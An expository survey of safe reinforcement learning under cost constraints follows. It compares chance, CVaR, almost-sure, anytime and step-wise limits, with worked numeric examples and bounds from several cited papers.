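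If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most α, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most α, so a standard CMDP algorithm can guarantee the chance constraint. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) proposed a relaxation of this type in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. The relaxation loses no reward if every unsafe episode contains exactly one unsafe step. But if an agent that leaves the safe set stays outside for ten steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is ten times the probability of an unsafe episode, so when α is 1%, the agent can be unsafe in at most 0.1% of episodes. Chen and colleagues prove that the lost reward is at most about λα, where λ is the optimal multiplier of the expected-cost problem. This bound isn't necessarily small when α is small, since λ may grow as α shrinks.

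Assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step, as the budget state does, eliminates the gap, but the agent then has to remember whether it has already taken an unsafe step.

The primal-dual algorithm of Chen and colleagues guarantees safety only on average over its iterations, a general weakness of primal-dual methods. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) claims to avoid this. It adds information to the state to turn the chance-constrained problem into a CMDP, then alternates between solving the problem for a fixed multiplier and adjusting the multiplier. The result is a single deterministic policy, rather than a mixture, that is both optimal and feasible. The algorithm runs offline with a known model, so it doesn't help an agent that must stay safe while learning.

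Lu and Yi instead test the trained policy on fresh episodes. In their synthetic problem, where α was 0.13, they trained a randomised policy on 168 million episodes and tested it on 602,267 new ones. The measured exceedance rate was 12.6%, and it stayed below 13% after they added a margin for sampling error, so they accepted the policy. Its reward was 4.295, compared with 4.404 for the best deterministic policy and about 4.510 for the best randomised policy they could find numerically. The theory for this algorithm guarantees that an accepted policy is safe, but not that its reward is close to the best possible.

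### Tossing a coin between two actions

Randomised policies did better, as the knapsack example would lead us to expect. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove that for continuous states and actions, under mild continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between only two actions in each state by flipping a biased coin. They require that whenever the agent is in the safe set, it stay there for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. The coin may differ from state to state because this requirement applies separately in each one, whereas a single limit on the whole episode needs only one coin.

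Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Shen and colleagues use an existing expected-cost algorithm, such as CPO, to train several policies at different safety levels. They then solve a small linear program to find the best pair of policies and the probability of playing each. If one policy never exceeds the limit and another does so 10% of the time, playing the second in a tenth of episodes gives an overall exceedance probability of 1%, though anyone present in one of those episodes faces a 10% risk.

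### Limiting the worst episodes

Under a chance constraint, further costs carry no penalty once an episode's cost has exceeded the threshold, so the optimal policy ignores cost for the rest of the episode. Suppose that in each of ten steps the agent can work, which earns 1 and costs 1, or rest. The threshold is 2, and the probability of exceeding it can be at most α = 1%. The best policy works twice in 99% of episodes and all ten times in the remaining 1%. Its expected cost is 2.08, so it would also violate an expected-cost limit of 2.

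Keeping the CVaR, the average cost of the worst share α of episodes, within the limit is stricter than the chance constraint, because if more than a share α of episodes were above the limit, the average of the worst ones would be above it too. These are four possible distributions of cost, with a limit of 2 and α = 1%:

| Cost of an episode | Expected cost | Exceedance probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
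| always 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 2 | 2.08 | 1% | 10 |
| 3 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 0.06 | 2% | 3 |
| 3 in 0.5% of episodes, otherwise 1 | 1.01 | 0.5% | 2 |

Only the third distribution violates the chance constraint, and only the second violates the expected-cost limit. Both violate the CVaR limit. The fourth satisfies it, so a CVaR limit still allows some episodes to exceed the threshold if the others in the worst 1% are far enough below it.

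CVaR fits into the same enlarged process. The CVaR of a total cost X is at most τ exactly when some number ν satisfies

ν + E[(X − ν)₊]/α ≤ τ.

For a fixed ν, the agent starts with an allowance of ν and incurs a new cost of 1 for every unit of the original cost beyond it. The CVaR limit then becomes a limit of α(τ − ν) on the expected new cost, and the planner repeats the calculation for different values of ν. In the fourth distribution, ν = 1 satisfies the limit because the average excess over 1 is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01.

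*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the first version of the 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues from the last section, handles both CVaR and chance constraints. It derives gradients for each and updates a multiplier alongside the policy. It guarantees convergence to a locally optimal policy but doesn't bound how much data this takes or what happens during learning. Yi and colleagues object that CVaR can be too conservative for someone whose requirement is a probability. The second distribution in the table, which CVaR rejects and the chance constraint accepts, supports their objection if exceeding the limit means a flat battery, since an overshoot of 8 is then no worse than one of 1.

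### What an allowance of 1% permits

When the chance constraint binds, the optimal policy exceeds the threshold with probability α, just as an optimal policy under a binding expected-cost limit has an expected cost equal to that limit. With α = 1%, about 100 of 10,000 episodes therefore exceed the threshold, and the count falls between 80 and 120 in most runs. Even in 100 episodes, the probability of at least one exceedance is 63%. To keep that probability at 5% over 10,000 episodes, α would have to be about 5 in a million. Confirming such a rate by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take almost 600,000 episodes without an exceedance.

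The 100 episodes can also exceed the limit by a lot. In the example with ten steps of work, each would have a cost of 10, five times the limit.

Exceedances can also be concentrated in certain starting states. Lu and Yi average the exceedance probability over the starting state, so a policy may exceed the threshold every time it starts in a state that comes up in 1% of episodes. Yi and colleagues prevent this for particular starting states by imposing the constraint on each one separately.

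## Limits that must hold at every step or in every episode

A chance constraint with α = 1% still permits about 100 in 10,000 episodes to exceed the limit. If even one such episode is too many, α must be 0, and the limit then applies to every episode that could occur. This changes which policies are best and how hard they are to find.

### Almost-sure and anytime constraints

An almost-sure constraint requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every possible episode:

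P(c₁ + … + c_H ≤ τ, under π) = 1.

An anytime constraint requires the same of the running total at every step:

P(c₁ + … + c_h ≤ τ for every h from 1 to H, under π) = 1.

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls and the two constraints are identical. They differ when costs can be negative. In an example from *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a car's cost is the fuel it burns, its limit is the capacity of its tank, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 2 units, the first road burns 3, and a station at the end of the road supplies 2. The total cost is 1, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but the car runs out of fuel before it reaches the station.

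A policy that is optimal under an expected-cost limit can violate these constraints by any amount. Suppose that in each episode the agent can idle, which earns and costs nothing; do a steady job, which earns 1 and costs 2; or gamble, which earns 6 and costs 10. The limit is 2. The steady job is the best choice under an almost-sure constraint. The best policy under an expected-cost limit is to gamble with probability 0.2 and idle otherwise, which earns 1.2 on average and exceeds the limit by 8 in a fifth of episodes. If the gamble earned 600 and cost 1,000, the agent would take it with probability 0.002, still earn 1.2 on average, and exceed the limit by 998 each time it gambled. A chance constraint doesn't rule out the gamble, since it limits only how often the agent may take it.

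Tightening the expected-cost limit doesn't solve the problem. The gamble earns 0.6 per unit of cost and the steady job only 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble under every limit between 0 and 2. Only a limit of 0 rules out the gamble, and it also rules out the steady job.

Ignoring past costs can also lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. With α = 0, the delivery van from the last section can take the fast route half of the time if it tracks its allowance, but never if it ignores the cost of its first trip. Ignoring that cost therefore loses half of the fast route's reward, which is 500 per episode if the route earns 1,000.

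Randomising, however, no longer helps. If a randomised policy never breaks the limit, none of the actions it might take can lead to a violation while the agent keeps following the policy. The agent can therefore always take whichever of these actions has the highest expected total reward, without breaking the limit or losing reward. So if the agent tracks its accumulated cost, there is an optimal policy that is deterministic.

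A slight change in the limit can also cause a jump in the best achievable reward. If the gamble isn't available and the limit falls from 2 to 1.99, the best reward under an almost-sure constraint drops from 1 to 0, because the steady job always costs 2. Under an expected-cost limit it would drop only to 0.995. An agent with even a tiny error in its estimate of the costs or the limit may therefore be far from the best reward.

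### The knapsack problem and two ways to approximate

Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard even with a single state, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At step i the agent either packs item i, which earns a reward equal to the item's value and incurs a cost equal to its weight, or leaves it. The cost limit is the weight the sack can hold, so the best policy is the best selection of items. Allowing the agent to randomise lets a linear program find the best policy under an expected-cost limit, but it doesn't help under an anytime constraint.

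Computation time again depends on the number of different running totals of cost. With 15 items of arbitrary weight there can be 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals, and the exact method in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* took about a minute on such a problem. If the costs have few digits, many totals coincide and the exact method is fast. With two limits, such as fuel and time, even finding a policy that always respects both is NP-hard.

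For a single limit, the paper gives an approximation that rounds costs down to a grid. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best compliant policy but may exceed the limit by a small amount ε. To prevent this, the user can lower the limit by ε beforehand. Every episode then complies with the original limit, but the policy is only guaranteed to earn at least as much as the best policy for the lower limit. That policy can be much worse, because the best reward can jump when the limit changes slightly. In tests on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps, the two versions earned nearly the same reward. Problems with 100 steps took at most about 2 seconds to solve when the policy could exceed the limit by 10%.

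McMahan avoids this trade-off by rounding rewards instead of costs. The state carries a demand v, the expected reward that the agent still has to earn. In state s with demand v, the agent chooses an action a and a new demand v(s′) for every possible next state, such that

r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ≥ v, summed over all next states s′.

Among the choices that satisfy this, the planner takes the one with the lowest worst-case cost, which is the cost of a plus the largest worst-case cost of meeting v(s′) from any possible next state. It then finds the highest initial demand whose worst-case cost is within the limit. Since the method never rounds a cost, the policy always complies with the limit, and it earns at most ε less than the best deterministic policy. Considering only deterministic policies does not lower the best achievable reward here.

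The running time is of order H⁷S⁵A/ε³ when rewards are at most 1. For S = 5, A = 3, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 94 trillion operations, ignoring constant factors. McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result matters mainly because it shows that one almost-sure or anytime limit is computationally easier than a chance constraint, for which no such approximation exists unless P = NP.

These methods need to know which costs and next states are possible, and data alone can't establish this. If an event hasn't occurred in 10,000 tries, its probability could still be as high as about 0.03%, and an almost-sure constraint doesn't allow violations with even that probability. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* leaves open how an agent could learn a policy that satisfies such a constraint without violating it while learning.

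### Another meaning of "anytime"

Some papers use "anytime" for a limit that holds no matter when training stops. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents RL-SGF, an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps and should return a safe policy whenever the user interrupts it. A policy is safe here if its expected discounted cost is within the limit.

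Each update moves the parameters towards higher reward while limiting an upper bound on the new expected cost. This bound is a linear approximation of the cost plus a quadratic term, and it is never lower than the true cost if the step size is small enough. The algorithm chooses the step so that one update reduces the distance to the limit by at most a fixed fraction. With exact values, updating a safe policy therefore always produces another safe policy.

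In practice, the agent estimates the costs and gradients from episodes it plays with the current policy. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with enough episodes, an update turns a safe policy into another safe policy with at least a prescribed probability. That probability applies to each update, so if it is 99%, the theorem alone guarantees only about a 37% chance that 100 updates are all safe. This kind of anytime guarantee is similar to a guarantee of zero violation, and it also doesn't bound how many episodes exceed the limit.

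### Limits on single steps

An agent that learns in an unknown environment can aim for a more modest goal, which is to make unsafe steps rare and eventually stop taking them. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state s a mean cost c(s) and set a limit ℓ for a single step. A state is unsafe if c(s) > ℓ, and the agent observes the cost of a state only with noise. They count the violation as

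Σₖ Σₕ [c(sₕ) − ℓ]₊,

where sₕ is the state that the agent actually visits at step h of episode k. Cheap steps can't offset expensive ones, and neither can other episodes that the policy might have produced.

The agent also has to recognise safe states from which it may be unable to avoid unsafe ones. For example, a car that hasn't hit a wall may already be too close to brake in time. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if it is unsafe itself, or if every available action has a positive probability of leading to a potentially unsafe state at the next step. The agent can find all such states by working backwards from the last step. To do this, it needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

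Their algorithm, SUCBVI, does the same with estimates. Before each episode, it

- subtracts the half-width √(2 ln(SK/δ)/n) from the average observed cost of each state, where n is the number of visits, and marks the state as unsafe if the result is still above ℓ;
- works backwards and also marks every state in which each action has already led to a marked state;
- plans for the highest optimistic reward, using only actions that have never led to a marked state.

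At first nothing is marked, so the agent treats everything as safe, which applies OptCMDP's optimism to single states. If the agent ends up in a marked state, it ignores cost and maximises reward, since no action there is known to be safe. The bound allows for this, but someone running a real system would probably want the agent to limit the damage.

The violation bound has two parts. In an episode where every transition has occurred before, the agent visits only unmarked states, and the mean cost of an unmarked state exceeds ℓ by at most twice the half-width. Adding this up over all T = KH steps gives order √(ST), by the same sum of 1/√n as for OptCMDP. In the other episodes, the agent makes a transition it has never seen before. This can happen at most S²AH times, once for each combination of step, state, action and next state, and can spoil at most H steps each time. The total is

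Õ( √(ST) + S²AH² ).

Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with low regret on all problems must incur a violation of order √(ST) on some of them. Their regret bound is of order √(H²SAT). (The abstract gives √(H³SAT), probably because the same bound is √(H³SAK) when written in terms of K.)

If every unsafe state exceeds ℓ by at least g, the first part shrinks to S/g. The agent can then visit an unsafe state only about 8 ln(SK/δ)/g² times before marking it, so the violation grows only logarithmically with K.

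### From a violation bound to a count of episodes

The sum also limits the number of unsafe episodes, because it runs over steps the agent actually takes. Every episode that enters an unsafe state adds at least g to the total, so there can be at most (total violation)/g such episodes. For S = 5, A = 3, H = 10 and g = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is (5/0.5 + 7,500)/0.5, or about 15,000 episodes, which is 0.0015% of a billion episodes. With an expected-cost limit of 2 and whole-number costs, the corresponding share tended to two thirds.

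An expected-cost bound can give a similar count if the limit is 0, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. OptCMDP's bound on the positive-part violation then limits the average number of unsafe episodes to order H²√(S²AK), or about 27 million (2.7%) for a billion episodes. But a limit of 0 leaves no safety gap, so the pessimistic algorithms that guarantee zero violation don't apply.

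### The first unsafe action

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* extends the approach to costs that depend on the action as well as the state, and counts unsafe episodes directly. An action is unsafe if its mean cost is above ℓ, or if it could lead to a state in which every action is unsafe. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, rules out actions much as SUCBVI does. It also adapts its reward estimates to the observed variance, but not its cost estimates. An action whose cost is nearly always zero but occasionally very high shows no variance until the first high cost, so a narrow interval based on variance could make it look safe too soon.

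The count rests on the first unsafe action in each episode. Everything the agent did before it was safe, so the agent is in a state that a safe policy could also have reached. That state has at least one safe action, and with high probability SVAE never rules out a safe action. The agent was therefore choosing among actions that it still considered possibly safe, and it picked one that isn't. This can happen only a limited number of times per action. If the mean cost is above ℓ by Δ, the lower end of the cost interval rises above ℓ after at most 8ι/Δ² visits, where ι = ln(32S²AHK/δ), and the agent then drops the action for good. Each unsafe episode uses up one of these mistakes. If M unsafe actions exist and all of them exceed ℓ by at least Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of episodes with an unsafe action is at most

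M (1 + 8ι/Δ²).

Suppose S = 5, A = 3, H = 10, Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and one of the three actions is safe in every state at every step. M is then 100, and the bound gives, with all constants included:

| Episodes K | Episodes with an unsafe action, at most | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 538,000 | 54% |
| 100 million | 630,000 | 0.63% |
| 10 billion | 722,000 | 0.007% |

The start is slow, but the share goes to zero. An expected-cost guarantee with a positive limit can't promise this.

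Actions that are dangerous only through their consequences take much longer to rule out. Consider an action that has zero immediate cost but leads, with probability 1/1,000, to a state in which all three actions exceed ℓ by 0.2. The agent must reach that state often enough to reject all three actions, but it gets there on average only once in 1,000 tries. The paper's measure of difficulty is 1/0.2² = 25 for an action that exceeds ℓ by 0.2 directly, and 3 × 25 × 1,000 = 75,000 for this one. The number of unsafe episodes is at most of order 𝒞, apart from logarithms, where 𝒞 is the sum of this measure over all unsafe actions in states that safe policies can reach. Most of these episodes would be harmless, since 999 of 1,000 tries of the action in the example never reach the bad state.

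Much of this exploration is unavoidable. For a family of simple tree-shaped problems, the paper proves that any method that reliably rules out unsafe actions needs a number of tries proportional to the same measure. The regret bound also contains 𝒞, along with a term that depends on how much the total reward varies under safe policies. If the total reward doesn't vary, the regret on a given problem grows only logarithmically with K. Safety limits can therefore make rewards easier to learn about when they exclude the actions with random outcomes.

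### Limits on the episode total

The same theorem covers an almost-sure limit on the total cost of an episode, if costs are known whole numbers. With the budget states of the last section, only the step that exceeds the allowance costs 1, so the step limit can be 1/2. An action is unsafe if it exceeds the allowance or could lead to a state from which the agent can't be sure to stay within it. Every episode whose total cost exceeds τ contains an unsafe action, so the number of these episodes is at most of order 𝒞, again apart from logarithms.

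Without budget states, one could set the step limit to τ/H. For τ = 2 and H = 10 the limit is 0.2, which keeps the total cost within 2 if costs aren't random. But it also forbids every step that costs 1, although two such steps would stay within the budget.

### What these guarantees require

Both step-wise papers assume that some policy starting from the initial state never takes an unsafe action. This means that a safe action is available in every state the policy can reach, which is a strong requirement in a noisy environment. If a car's brakes fail with probability one in a million whatever the agent does, and the failure can cause a crash, then no policy is safe and neither theorem applies. A chance constraint with α = 0.001% could still be satisfied.

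"Unsafe" also refers to mean costs. An action that costs 0 or 1 with equal probability has a mean cost of 0.5, so it is safe under a step limit of 0.5, but its realised cost exceeds the limit half the time. The count of unsafe episodes therefore bounds the number of episodes with a step above the limit only if each state and action has a fixed cost. A cost of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise meets this condition if the state records whether a collision has happened.

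Finally, the agent takes some unsafe steps while it learns. As with zero violation, it can avoid them only with prior knowledge. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* cites two papers that assume such knowledge. A 2021 paper by Sanae Amani and colleagues relies on known safe actions. In a 2023 paper by Ming Shi and colleagues, the agent knows which transitions are possible and starts with a set of states and actions known to be safe.
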